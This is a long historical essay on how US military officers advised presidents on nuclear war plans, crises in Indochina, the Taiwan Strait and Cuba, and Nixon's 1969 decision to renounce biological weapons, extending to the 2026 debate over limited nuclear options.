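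McNamara's instructions for the next plan, SIOP-63, called for separate attacks on Soviet nuclear forces, on other military targets and on cities, and for ways to hold back attacks on China and Eastern Europe. The plan took effect in August 1962, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), two months before the Cuban missile crisis. A president could now in principle spare China, but the expected destruction hardly fell. The National Security Archive describes the first plan revised under McNamara as still "massively destructive".

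His reform also gave the Air Force a new argument for a larger force, because a strategy of destroying Soviet missiles and sparing cities needs more American missiles each time the Soviet Union builds another. General Power told the new administration that he might want 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara eventually settled on 1,000. In public McNamara fell back on "assured destruction", the ability to destroy a set share of the Soviet population and industry after absorbing a first strike. This standard let him limit the number of weapons to buy, but it didn't specify where the planners in Omaha should aim them.

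The option to spare China would also have been of little use if the president had died in an attack, because until 1968 the Furtherance instructions called for striking both China and the Soviet Union.

### The 1974 guidance and Butler's review

President Nixon complained publicly in 1970 that a president facing a nuclear attack should not have to choose between killing civilians en masse and doing nothing. His administration did not change the guidance until January 1974, when he signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, ordering the Pentagon to prepare limited nuclear options. If deterrence failed, the aim was to end the war early, at the lowest possible level of violence, while keeping enough weapons in reserve to threaten the enemy with worse attacks.

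Military planners and civilians disagreed about what counted as a "limited" nuclear attack. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Kaplan recounts that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked for a limited option in case Soviet forces invaded Iran. The officers proposed nearly 200 nuclear weapons against military targets on the Soviet side of the border. Kissinger was furious, but when they returned with a plan for only a handful of weapons, he thought it too weak to impress anyone. The officers may have been obstructive, but Kissinger had also asked for an attack that would frighten the Soviet leadership without provoking it, and nobody could define how large that attack should be.

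General Lee Butler, who took over Strategic Air Command in January 1991, made the deepest cuts to the target list. He reviewed it entry by entry and, by his own account, cut it from more than 10,000 targets to a few thousand. He later called the plan one of the most absurd documents he had ever read, and after retiring he campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons.

Butler had help from civilians. Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official working for Defence Secretary Dick Cheney, had begun his own review of the SIOP in 1989. According to Kaplan's *The Bomb* (2020), Miller's team insisted on seeing which weapons were assigned to which targets, information their predecessors had not managed to get. They found dozens of weapons aimed at single sites. Planners had applied the damage requirements separately to each category of target, so they assigned separate weapons to a headquarters, a factory and an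 air base in the same city.

It is hard to give either man sole credit. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December, which took whole countries off the target list. But SIOP-62 had survived the objections of a president, a science adviser and several senior officers. The review around 1991 succeeded where they had failed because Cheney backed it, his staff had access to the details, and the general in charge of the planners wanted the same result. The review lowered the danger at least in the sense that any attack a president ordered would have been smaller.

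### President Obama's three attempts

Three decades of civilian effort had shown that ignorance of the details weakens a president. *Principals with Agency* (Alice Hunt Friend and Sharon Weiner, 2022) compared three fields of policy to test whether giving civilians more information and rival experts solves this problem. The military's preference won in special operations, where the armed forces had a near-monopoly of expertise, but also in cyber operations and nuclear weapons, where civilian leaders had plenty of other advice.

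In Prague in April 2009, President Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons, though he added that it might not come in his lifetime. In the meantime, he wanted the United States to have fewer of them and to rely on them less. Friend and Weiner follow three attempts to turn these aims into policy.

The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of what nuclear weapons are for, was the first attempt. Obama rejected an early draft as too traditional, and James Miller, a Pentagon civilian who had written his doctoral thesis on radical cuts, took over the writing. Obama, Vice President Biden and Miller leaned towards a promise of no first use or the related "sole purpose" policy of keeping the weapons only to answer a nuclear attack. Outside experts, including former defence secretary William Perry, also pressed for less reliance on nuclear weapons.

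Defence Secretary Robert Gates, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command, opposed both versions. They argued that such a promise would reduce flexibility, worry allies and make it harder to hit targets that might soon disappear. Obama offered the compromise. The published review said that deterring nuclear attack was the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons, which left room for other roles. It did promise not to use the weapons against countries that had none and were keeping their non-proliferation commitments.

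The next attempt, ordered in November 2011, addressed the war plan itself. Obama wanted to go below the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads allowed by New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia. General Robert Kehler, Chilton's successor, briefed civilian officials on the plan over four months. Jon Wolfsthal, an arms control specialist on the White House staff, argued for minimum deterrence, keeping only enough weapons to deter a threat to the country's existence. Civilians also wanted less reliance on launch on warning, the option to fire missiles after sensors detect an attack but before any warhead has landed.

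The White House staff reversed the usual procedure by naming specific numbers of weapons and asking the officers which targets each number would leave uncovered. In an earlier review of the war in Afghanistan, the military had offered several options, but only the one it favoured looked workable. The Joint Staff, the officers who work for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, resisted analysing the staff's numbers. When they did, they found that under revised targeting rules, which concentrated on key facilities, fewer warheads than New START allowed would cover every necessary target.

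Kehler and the service chiefs still said they would endorse cuts publicly only if Russia made similar ones. The review ended after almost two years with no reduction and with guidance much like that of earlier administrations. Kaplan attributes this outcome to Obama's fear of losing the chiefs' support for other policies, an explanation that Friend and Weiner repeat.

In the summer of 2016 Obama tried again, with the ideas of fewer land-based missiles and a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. His science adviser, John Holdren, offered ways to spend less on new missiles. The Air Force wanted to keep the existing number and said that delay would cost more. Defence Secretary Ash Carter at first refused even to have smaller missile forces analysed, saying the size of the arsenal was already settled. Carter also opposed a no-first-use promise, as did Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and Secretary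 of State John Kerry, who cited the fears of allies. Obama adopted neither idea.

### Did Obama defer, or was he persuaded?

Friend and Weiner conclude that civilians chose to defer to the military, even though they had the information and experts they needed to overrule it. They think the most likely reason is that opposing military advice is politically damaging and agreeing with it is useful. If they are right, hiring more civilian analysts will not strengthen civilian control.

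However, the military did not necessarily cause every outcome it wanted. In 2016 three cabinet secretaries opposed no first use, and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, played only a minor part in the decisive meeting. A president who changes his mind because his secretary of state tells him that allies are alarmed is taking diplomatic advice. Friend and Weiner acknowledge the cabinet split, but answer that Obama overruled these same officials on other matters. This shows that he could have overruled them on no first use too, but he may have thought they were right.

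The Senate also limited Obama. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and New START passed in December 2010, with 71 votes, only after he had promised large sums to modernise the arsenal. Before the 2012 election he put off a decision to eliminate some land-based missiles because it might have cost Jon Tester, a Democrat from Montana, his Senate seat, a concern that had little to do with respect for generals.

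Russia may have mattered most. Obama announced in Berlin in June 2013 that the United States could safely cut its deployed strategic weapons by up to a third, and that he would seek negotiated cuts with Russia. The chiefs' condition matched his own bargaining position, since he could not trade cuts he had already made. Russia did not take up the offer, and in 2014 it seized Crimea.

The 2011–13 review is nonetheless good evidence for Friend and Weiner. The officers' own analysis supported lower numbers, so they had no military case that the targets required more. They withheld their public endorsement, and if Kaplan is right, Obama valued it enough to give way. The decision on no first use is much weaker evidence, since civilians led the opposition. Friend and Weiner's study refutes the idea that civilians give way only because they lack information, but it is less convincing as proof that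 they gave way to officers in particular.

### Colby and the call for more options in 2026

In 2026 the pressure to change the plan came from a civilian, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defence for policy, who wanted more ways to use nuclear weapons. On 3 March he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the growth of China's arsenal alongside Russia's required "a fundamental rethink" (*To Receive an Update on the National Defense Strategy*, 2026). He promised a deeper, classified nuclear review but did not expect to hold a formal posture review of the kind every administration since 1994 had produced. He also said that most of the force's problems had more to do with money and execution than with strategy.

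Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chairman, had already complained at the hearing that the new defence strategy was "nearly silent on the role of nuclear weapons". In April Robert Kadlec, the defence secretary's civilian adviser on nuclear forces, testified in writing that officials were overseeing "the development of additional theater nuclear options" (Kadlec 2026). These are weapons for use within one region, including a sea-launched cruise missile due in the early 2030s.

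Colby gave his reasoning on 19 May at the National War College, in a speech published as *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (2026). He argued that the United States has to defend interests that are important but not vital to its survival, and that the nuclear powers threatening them may care more about the outcome. He said total victory over such an enemy is out of reach because even a defeated nuclear power can devastate the winner. He therefore wanted a strategy for limited war that makes aggression fail and leaves the enemy to decide whether to escalate. He left much of the detail to the officers in the audience and did not ask for new nuclear weapons.

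He came closer to asking on 5 August, at Strategic Command's annual conference near Omaha. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), he worried less about a mass attack on the United States than about a regional war that escalated after someone used a few nuclear weapons. He believed the country needed more "rational nuclear options" for that case. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, quotes him as saying that a very large strike might be so out of proportion to the dispute that political leaders would refuse to order it. Nixon had made a similar complaint in 1970.

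Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, took the same side. He told reporters that a greater variety of weapons and launchers in a region would leave an enemy unsure what it faced, and so less inclined to use nuclear weapons there. But the uncertainty could also make nuclear use more likely, because an enemy that cannot tell which American launchers carry nuclear weapons may treat a conventional strike as the start of a nuclear one.

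Some critics thought Colby was asking for too little. NBC News had reported that the review would put less weight on damage limitation, the ability to destroy enough of an enemy's nuclear forces to weaken its retaliation. An unnamed congressional staffer told NBC that this was inconsistent with President Trump's stated wish for a stronger deterrent. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that the administration was putting off deciding whether to keep this ability against Russia and China at the same time. *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* (Lyons, 2026) supports Colby on the narrower point that a force able to retaliate massively may still fall short if it lacks credible regional options.

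Others thought the whole direction was dangerous. On 30 September the journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, published Colby's written testimony for a closed Senate hearing that month. In it Colby said that the Pentagon was "increasing options available to the President" for deterring or responding to "a nuclear contingency". Klippenstein objected that the public had no say, and mocked the pairing of "rational" with "nuclear". He overstated his charge that the news media had ignored the subject, since NBC and Breaking Defense had covered the review in August. Some in Congress also objected to secrecy. PBS News' *Bipartisan criticism from senators about Pentagon briefing on U.S. defense strategy* (2026) reported that senators of both parties had called a Pentagon leader frustratingly opaque about military priorities.

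Much depends on whether the new options are for answering a nuclear attack or starting a nuclear war. Liang notes that Colby and Correll gave little indication of which. They said that public policy had not changed, but the existing policy already allows the United States to use nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances. In a 2022 report, Colby and a co-author had recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and China's defence industry. Chinese leaders would be unlikely to see nuclear strikes on factories in their own country as limited.

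Smaller nuclear options are easiest to justify after an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon, when a president with only large strikes available might do nothing or do something catastrophic. They are much harder to justify as a way to rescue a losing conventional war. The Iran episode also suggests that civilians who ask for limited options can't tell how limited those options are until they have seen the number of weapons, the targets and the expected deaths.

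The review will feed into new presidential employment guidance. The law requires the executive branch to send Congress a summary of any changes to that guidance 60 days before they take effect. Strategic Command will then write the plan.

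## Military advice in nuclear crises: Indochina, Taiwan and Cuba

In a crisis, officers also advise the president on whether to use the nuclear plans they have prepared. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2019) judges in *NC3 Decision Making* that presidents several times acted as a "catch" against more bellicose military advice, at least through the 1960s. Presidents did so over Taiwan in 1958 and Cuba in 1962, but a general was one of the firmest opponents of war in Indochina in 1954.

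### Indochina, 1954

In March 1954 the Viet Minh, the communist-led army fighting French rule in Vietnam, besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted American aircraft to help save it. He told General Paul Ely, the head of the French armed forces staff, that carriers could bring up to 350 fighters into action within two days. Radford refused to sign a paragraph saying that the two men fully agreed on intervention. But according to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Ely went home believing that Washington would quickly approve a French request.

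Staff officers were also studying nuclear weapons. A joint study committee concluded that three atomic weapons could defeat the Viet Minh forces around the fortress. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Army Planning Division Completes A Study*, army planners reached a similar conclusion on 25 March, but the other services heatedly criticised their study and General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, had it shelved. Radford sent the committee's conclusions to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles on 7 April, but Dulles showed no interest.

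Meanwhile, on 31 March, Radford had asked the service chiefs whether they should recommend an immediate offer of air support. Ridgway, who had taken over in Korea after Truman dismissed MacArthur, answered with "an emphatic and immediate 'No'", as he recorded in his *Memorandum by Chief of Staff, United States Army (Ridgway)* (1954). He thought that the chiefs had no business recommending for or against a war unless the president or the defence secretary asked them, because doing so would draw them into politics. He also argued that the battle would not decide the war, whoever won it, and that American intervention would greatly increase the risk of a general war for which the country was not ready.

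General Lemuel Shepherd, the Marine commandant, expected no significant results from an improvised air offensive against guerrillas, which he called "an unprofitable adventure" in his *Memorandum by the Commandant of the United States Marine Corps (Shepherd)* (1954). General Nathan Twining of the Air Force came closest to Radford's position. In his *Memorandum by the Chief of Staff, United States Air Force (Twining)* (1954), he gave a "qualified 'Yes'", provided that France accepted American command of the air and naval forces and granted Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia true sovereignty. France was unlikely to agree to these terms in time to save the garrison.

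President Eisenhower had set his own conditions for intervening on 25 March: the Indochinese states had to ask for help, the United Nations should approve, other countries had to join in, and Congress had to consent. When France asked for carrier aircraft on 4 April, Dulles consulted the president and refused to act without a coalition. Dien Bien Phu fell on 7 May.

Eisenhower's conditions might have kept the United States out even if Ridgway had supported intervention. But Ridgway's opposition prevented Radford from offering a united military recommendation, which a president would have found hard to reject. Ridgway's staff also estimated that the army would need another 500,000 men for a ground war, an expense that Eisenhower's defence budget did not allow for.

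Ridgway was willing to accept a larger war in some circumstances. In his memorandum of 6 April 1954, he called Indochina the wrong place to fight because the Viet Minh drew their strength from China. If the government decided it had to use force, he wanted it to begin mobilising and to warn China that the United States would destroy or neutralise that source of strength unless Chinese aid stopped. His advice lowered the danger only because the civilians did not think Indochina was worth a war.

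### The Taiwan Strait, 1958

The Nationalist government on Taiwan also held Quemoy and Matsu, small islands close to the Chinese mainland. On 23 August 1958 communist China began shelling Quemoy. Twining, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already told a cabinet meeting that American planes would respond to an attack by first dropping nuclear bombs of 10 to 15 kilotons, at most about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, on airfields near the port of Amoy, according to History News Network's *Eisenhower Advisers Discussed Using Nuclear Weapons in China*. If that failed, Twining saw no alternative to nuclear strikes deep inside China, as far north as Shanghai, according to a secret study quoted in The Express Tribune.

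The day after the shelling began, Air Force headquarters apparently told its Pacific commanders that any assault on the islands would bring immediate nuclear retaliation, "assuming presidential approval". The nuclear weapons analyst Hans Kristensen cites a declassified Air Force study for this. The chiefs then asked Eisenhower for permission to use nuclear weapons as soon as fighting broke out.

The services had bought weapons and trained mainly for nuclear war, which left Eisenhower few other options in the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis. The Air Force had stopped developing high-explosive weapons in the mid-1950s, and during the crisis the commander of one air division complained of "major deficiencies" in his ability to handle conventional bombs. Morton Halperin, who wrote a secret study of the crisis for RAND in 1966, told the National Security Archive in 2021 that the chiefs kept reminding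 Eisenhower they could fight for only a few hours without nuclear weapons.

Some civilians were uneasy. Dulles asked whether it made sense to rely on nuclear weapons if allied hostility would stop the United States from using them. Admiral Burke, still the head of the navy, replied that foreign leaders would soon see that a nuclear counterattack was in their interest. Gerard Smith, a State Department official, warned that the military plan carried a grave risk of general nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower agreed, according to Unredacted. But State Department officials did not always urge restraint. In *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Herter to Secretary of State Dulles*, Christian Herter recommended warning China that an attack on the islands would risk American military action, a policy he admitted carried "terribly serious risks".

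Eisenhower turned the chiefs down. He told the Air Force and navy to prepare to fight with conventional bombs first, and insisted that nobody use nuclear weapons without his approval, although a year earlier he had issued guidelines for giving commanders advance permission. According to Air Force histories released by the National Security Archive, the decision astounded the service's leaders. The histories explain that he refused because fallout would have killed civilians on Taiwanese territory as well as in China, and because the war might have spread.

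Eisenhower did not rule out using nuclear weapons later in the fighting. Halperin believes that only China's decision not to invade Quemoy prevented a nuclear war, though this is hard to establish. Later research suggests that Mao Zedong always meant to avoid a direct clash with American forces, so Eisenhower never had to decide what to do when the conventional bombs ran out. Under his order, American forces would still have answered an invasion with conventional weapons first, giving both governments a chance to stop. The order also pushed the Air Force to rebuild its stocks of conventional weapons, which gave later presidents more choice.

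### The chiefs meet Kennedy, 19 October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. That afternoon the Joint Chiefs agreed that an attack should cover all significant military targets on the island, not just the missiles, according to the JFK Library. By the evening of 18 October Kennedy was leaning towards a naval blockade.

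The chiefs met at nine on the morning of October 19, 1962, to settle what they would tell President Kennedy. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19* list a surprise attack on a comprehensive set of targets, continued reconnaissance and a complete blockade. The chiefs would have given the British prime minister, and possibly the West German chancellor, two hours' notice. The heads of the army, navy and air force favoured an invasion, but General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman, was against committing the country to one in advance.

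Kennedy saw them at 9:45 and secretly recorded the meeting. Naftali and Zelikow (2001), who edited the transcript for *The Presidential Recordings*, describe him as respectful of the chiefs but sceptical. Less than three weeks earlier he had lost patience with the army's slow response to a riot at the University of Mississippi. The five officers gave him different reasons for much the same advice:

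- Taylor argued that if the United States did not respond in Cuba, nobody would believe its promise to defend West Berlin. He also told Kennedy about the plan's two main weaknesses, that a strike might miss some missiles and that it would damage America's alliances.
- General Curtis LeMay, now the Air Force chief of staff, saw no choice except immediate military action. He wanted to destroy the missiles, aircraft, radars and communications together, because surviving aircraft could attack the south-eastern United States.
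- Admiral George Anderson, the head of the navy, was confident that he could enforce a blockade. But it would bring an immediate confrontation with Soviet ships and do nothing about the weapons already in Cuba.
- General Earle Wheeler, the army's chief of staff, called an air strike, a blockade and an invasion the course of lowest risk for the American people. Only by occupying the island could the United States be sure that it had found every missile.
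- General David Shoup, the Marine commandant who had objected to SIOP-62, asked why missiles in Cuba were intolerable when the country had lived for months with a larger Soviet threat. If Kennedy did want to remove them, Shoup advised going in with enough force for a quick and decisive success.

The chiefs believed that a decisive strike was safer than delay. LeMay thought that a blockade would give the Soviet forces time to hide their mobile missiles and prepare their aircraft, and that the United States would then "drift into a war" on worse terms. Anderson agreed that far more Americans would probably die if the United States fought later. Shoup added that each day of waiting would tie down a larger force, which would be unavailable for Berlin, Korea or South Vietnam. This was a strong argument for fighting before the missiles were ready if war was coming anyway, but a much weaker one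 if there was a good chance of avoiding war.

LeMay was sure there was not. He said a blockade would lead "right into war" and called it "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". The comparison was pointed because Kennedy's father, as ambassador to Britain, had supported appeasement.

Kennedy answered mainly by talking about Berlin. He expected the Soviet Union to seize West Berlin, which NATO could not defend with conventional forces, if the United States attacked Cuba. He would then have only one alternative, "to fire nuclear weapons—which is a hell of an alternative". He also thought the European allies would blame him for losing Berlin over an island they cared little about.

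LeMay disagreed. He predicted that the Soviets would not retaliate so long as Kennedy made it clear that the United States would fight for Berlin, and said they had backed down before when the Americans stood firm, as in Lebanon in 1958. Kennedy replied that Soviet leaders could not let him "kill a lot of Russians and not do anything". Taylor expected the Soviets to respond for the sake of prestige, but only in a limited way.

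Taking up Shoup's question, Kennedy also doubted that the missiles mattered much militarily. He said the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities, and that the country would be destroyed whether 80 or 100 million people died. The missiles added to an existing danger. He thought the political damage of doing nothing was the better reason to act.

The tape kept running after the president and Taylor had left. Shoup complained to LeMay and Wheeler about piecemeal action and said that anyone who attacked only the missiles would be "screwed". He seems to have feared a half-hearted attack most, although his earlier question had sounded like an argument for restraint.

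### Why Kennedy chose the blockade

The chiefs came closer to persuading Kennedy than their reputation suggests. Naftali and Zelikow think he was less sure of the blockade after the meeting. Before leaving Washington that morning, he asked McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, to keep the option of an air strike open. Bundy had switched overnight to supporting a strike. Several other civilians also supported one, including Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, CIA director John McCone and Dean Acheson, who had been Truman's secretary of state.

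Defence Secretary Robert McNamara opposed the strike. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, said a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor was "not in our traditions" and wanted a course that gave the Soviet Union a chance to pull back. When the chiefs met again that afternoon, LeMay and Anderson said they would accept a 24-hour delay so that the government could inform its allies. They evidently cared less about surprise than about getting the attack approved.

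Kennedy settled on the blockade on 20 October. The next day General Walter Sweeney, whose aircraft would have carried out the air strike, told him that even under the best conditions the strike would probably not destroy all the known missiles. Taylor said it would likely destroy 90 per cent of them. This undercut the main military argument for striking first, since a single surviving missile could destroy an American city.

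Kennedy had told the chiefs that a blockade was meant to avoid nuclear war by escalation and to keep "some degree of control". It also left him free to bomb Cuba a week later if the blockade failed, whereas an air strike that killed Soviet soldiers would have been irreversible. He announced the blockade on television on 22 October.

### General Power's message

The blockade began on 24 October, and Strategic Air Command went to Defence Condition 2, the second-highest of five alert levels. Most other American forces stayed one level lower. About one in eight of the command's B-52 bombers was now in the air at any time, carrying nuclear weapons.

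The Joint Chiefs had authorised the alert. General Power then spoke to his bases by radio without code, so that Soviet listeners could understand him. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official during the crisis who later wrote a history of it, concluded that Power had done this on his own initiative, without the knowledge of the president or McNamara.

Power's message was sober. He told his commanders that the situation was serious, asked them to use calm judgement and said that anyone unsure what to do should contact headquarters if there was time. He may have wanted to frighten Moscow, or just to steady his crews. Soviet intelligence would probably have noticed the alert anyway, and the broadcast's effect on Soviet leaders is uncertain. But Power had sent a signal about nuclear readiness without asking Kennedy, who was weighing every signal to Khrushchev that week.

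### What Washington did not know about Cuba

The chiefs and Kennedy were arguing about missiles that could reach American cities. Neither knew that the Soviet force in Cuba also had nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. These included about 80 warheads for short-range cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and six bombs for light aircraft. Anderson mentioned short-range cruise missiles at the 19 October meeting, but he thought they were mainly for coastal defence. The Soviet Union also had some 42,000 troops on the island, several times the American estimate. American officials did not learn of the tactical warheads until 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, disclosed their presence at a conference in Havana.

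General Issa Pliyev commanded these forces, and his instructions changed during the autumn. According to Soviet accounts, Khrushchev told him in July that he could use the tactical weapons on his own judgement if the Americans invaded and he could not reach Moscow. On 8 September the General Staff drafted a written order giving him this authority, but Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky never signed it. Historians therefore disagree about whether Pliyev ever had valid advance permission.

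The later orders are clearer. On 22 October the Soviet leadership met shortly before Kennedy's broadcast, afraid that he would announce an invasion. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), found that the leaders considered letting Pliyev use tactical nuclear weapons but decided against it, and ordered him to resist an attack with everything except the nuclear warheads. On 27 October Moscow repeated the ban and named each type of weapon it covered.

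Written orders did not give Moscow full control. That same day, two of Pliyev's generals could not find him and, without permission from Moscow, ordered an anti-aircraft unit to shoot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, killing its pilot. The weapon was conventional, and separate officers looked after the nuclear warheads, so the incident does not show that Pliyev's men would have used the warheads too. But the generals acted without permission even though no invasion was under way and communications with Moscow still worked.

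### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had also sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the crew apparently never received the message. The submarine's batteries were running down, the heat inside was extreme, and the crew had been out of contact with Moscow.

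Unlike these events, what the officers said to one another is not well documented. The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard, who told it some four decades later. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also travelling on B-59. In Orlov's account, he helped to calm Savitsky, and the captain decided to surface.

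Orlov's recollection does not describe the vote found in the popular version, in which three officers had to agree to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian who examined the Russian evidence in 2005, found that the submariners also disagreed about what their orders on the nuclear torpedoes had been, and another captain in the group doubted that Savitsky had come close to firing. Arkhipov, who died in 1998, left only a short account, mostly about what happened after B-59 surfaced. American aircraft flew low over the boat and fired near it, and he thought a captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack and dived to fight.

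Arkhipov's submarine certainly carried a nuclear torpedo, and he probably had a calming influence, but it is much less certain that he personally prevented a launch. Nobody in Washington knew about the torpedo, so neither Kennedy nor the chiefs could take it into account when they discussed the risks of a blockade.

### What if Kennedy had taken the chiefs' advice?

The chiefs preferred to attack on Tuesday 23 October, and Taylor said that an invasion could begin seven days later. The air attack would have killed many Soviet soldiers. Soviet crews probably could not have fired the long-range missiles in response at once, because they needed hours to prepare them and stored the warheads separately. But some of the launchers and most of the warheads would probably have survived the first day, since American intelligence did not know where the warheads were.

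A surprise attack would have created a further danger that nobody in the room could have foreseen. Moscow sent Pliyev its ban on using nuclear weapons because it knew that Kennedy was about to speak. If bombs had fallen on 23 October without any public warning, Pliyev might have had only Khrushchev's looser instructions from the summer. He would also have been under attack, perhaps with his communications cut, which was the situation those instructions covered.

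An invasion would have been more dangerous still. American troops would have landed within range of the Luna rockets, and the base at Guantánamo was within range of the cruise missiles. If Pliyev had used even one of these nuclear weapons, Kennedy would have come under enormous pressure to reply in kind. The nuclear use he feared in Berlin could have begun in Cuba instead.

Some of the chiefs' reasoning looks better with hindsight. Kennedy seems to have exaggerated the threat to Berlin. According to Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky, Khrushchev angrily refused when a Soviet diplomat suggested pressuring the city during the crisis. The chiefs were also right that delay would help the Soviet forces, which brought more missiles to readiness and moved nuclear cruise missiles closer to Guantánamo during the week of the blockade. But these preparations made an attack more dangerous every day,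 and on 27 October the chiefs still recommended attacking within two days unless the Soviet Union was clearly dismantling the missiles.

LeMay's central prediction, that the blockade would lead to war, was wrong. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The settlement dismayed LeMay and Anderson, though it achieved the aim all the chiefs had set out on 19 October, which was to get Soviet nuclear missiles out of Cuba.

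Even in hindsight, no one can know how likely war was under either policy. Khrushchev might have let an air strike go unanswered, as LeMay expected, because the United States had far more nuclear weapons that could reach the other side's territory. Pliyev might have held back even under fire. Kennedy's blockade also carried serious risks, since enforcing it led to the navy's encounter with B-59. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

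## Three decisions to give up weapons: 1969, 1991 and 2022

Officers also advise presidents in peacetime on whether the country should keep a weapon. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, and Joe Biden tried to cancel a nuclear cruise missile in 2022. The Joint Chiefs argued against Nixon's decision, but the chairman in 1991 had proposed part of Bush's plan before Bush took it up. Several of the most senior officers told Congress that they disagreed with Biden, and Congress continued to fund the missile.

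### Nixon's review of biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. By 1969 it had anthrax and other lethal agents, "incapacitants" meant to make people too ill to fight, and diseases to destroy an enemy's crops. The lethal stocks were small and included 220 pounds of anthrax. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) traces the review of the programme to Defence Secretary Melvin Laird. Public criticism of the programme was growing because of the Vietnam War, and in April Laird asked the White House to study the subject before the criticism got worse.

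The National Security Council staff set out four choices. The country could keep a full range of weapons, keep only the incapacitants, do research for both offence and defence, or do research for defence alone. Laird's office recommended the last. According to the staff's summary, every other agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed.

Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy put the chiefs' case to Henry Kissinger on 30 October (National Security Council, *NSC Review Group Meeting*, 1969). He argued that a strict nuclear arms agreement might one day leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological arsenal with nothing to match it. Without on-site inspection, he said, nobody could tell whether another country was making such weapons. He also saw no point in purely defensive research, because the forces needed offensive weapons to test their defences. He suggested that incapacitants could be used to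 capture an island, where the victims would run a high fever for a week or ten days. He conceded that some children and some old or sick people might die.

The civilians mostly argued that the weapons were of little use. Germs spread unpredictably and take days to make people ill. A country might not know for some time that it had been attacked, and retaliating with germs would be just as slow. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, estimated that it would take perhaps two weeks to detect an attack and another two to retaliate. The United States also already had nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack.

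A panel of scientists advising the president had recommended destroying the stocks, and DuBridge repeated their advice in October. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent his former colleague Kissinger studies that reached a similar conclusion. The State Department had no formal position in October, but by 17 November one of its senior officials was urging Secretary of State William Rogers to support Laird.

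The full council met the next day. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the programme as cheap insurance, according to the minutes in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014). The agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, but would take two or three years to reopen if the government closed it.

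Wheeler wanted to keep both the stocks and the plant. But he also said that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with a massive conventional or nuclear strike, which left little use for the biological weapons. Later in the meeting he gave up most of his position. "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]," he said, and he asked for a minimal research programme aimed at defence.

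That remark explains much of the result. The chiefs cared more about nerve gas, which they thought they might need in Europe against Soviet forces with larger supplies. Laird feared that the country would soon lose its chemical weapons, because people who opposed germ warfare also opposed gas. He wanted to separate the two issues by renouncing germ weapons while defending gas.

Nixon agreed. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), dated 25 November, he renounced biological warfare but kept chemical weapons for retaliation. He limited biological research to defence but allowed any offensive work that the defence required, as the chiefs had also wanted. Mauroni thinks the attempt to separate chemical from biological weapons failed politically. Congress went on treating them alike, which held back the modernisation of chemical arms.

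Nixon announced the decision a week after the meeting. He expected the armed services committees to oppose him, so he explained it to selected members of Congress over breakfast that morning. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the head of the navy, was among those who helped him explain it, and his presence made it harder to complain that the president had ignored the military.

### Toxins, the 1972 convention and the Soviet programme

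The order had not settled what to do about toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Toxins cannot multiply or spread from person to person, so as weapons they behave like chemicals, even when bacteria produce them. The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, which is lethal, and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial toxin that incapacitates people.

The chiefs thought only the incapacitant was worth developing, but they wanted to keep the option of making toxins by any method. Laird's department preferred to allow only toxins that chemists could synthesise without bacteria, though nobody in the United States yet knew how to do this. In *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser*, DuBridge supported this compromise because it would show that the services no longer needed a biological plant.

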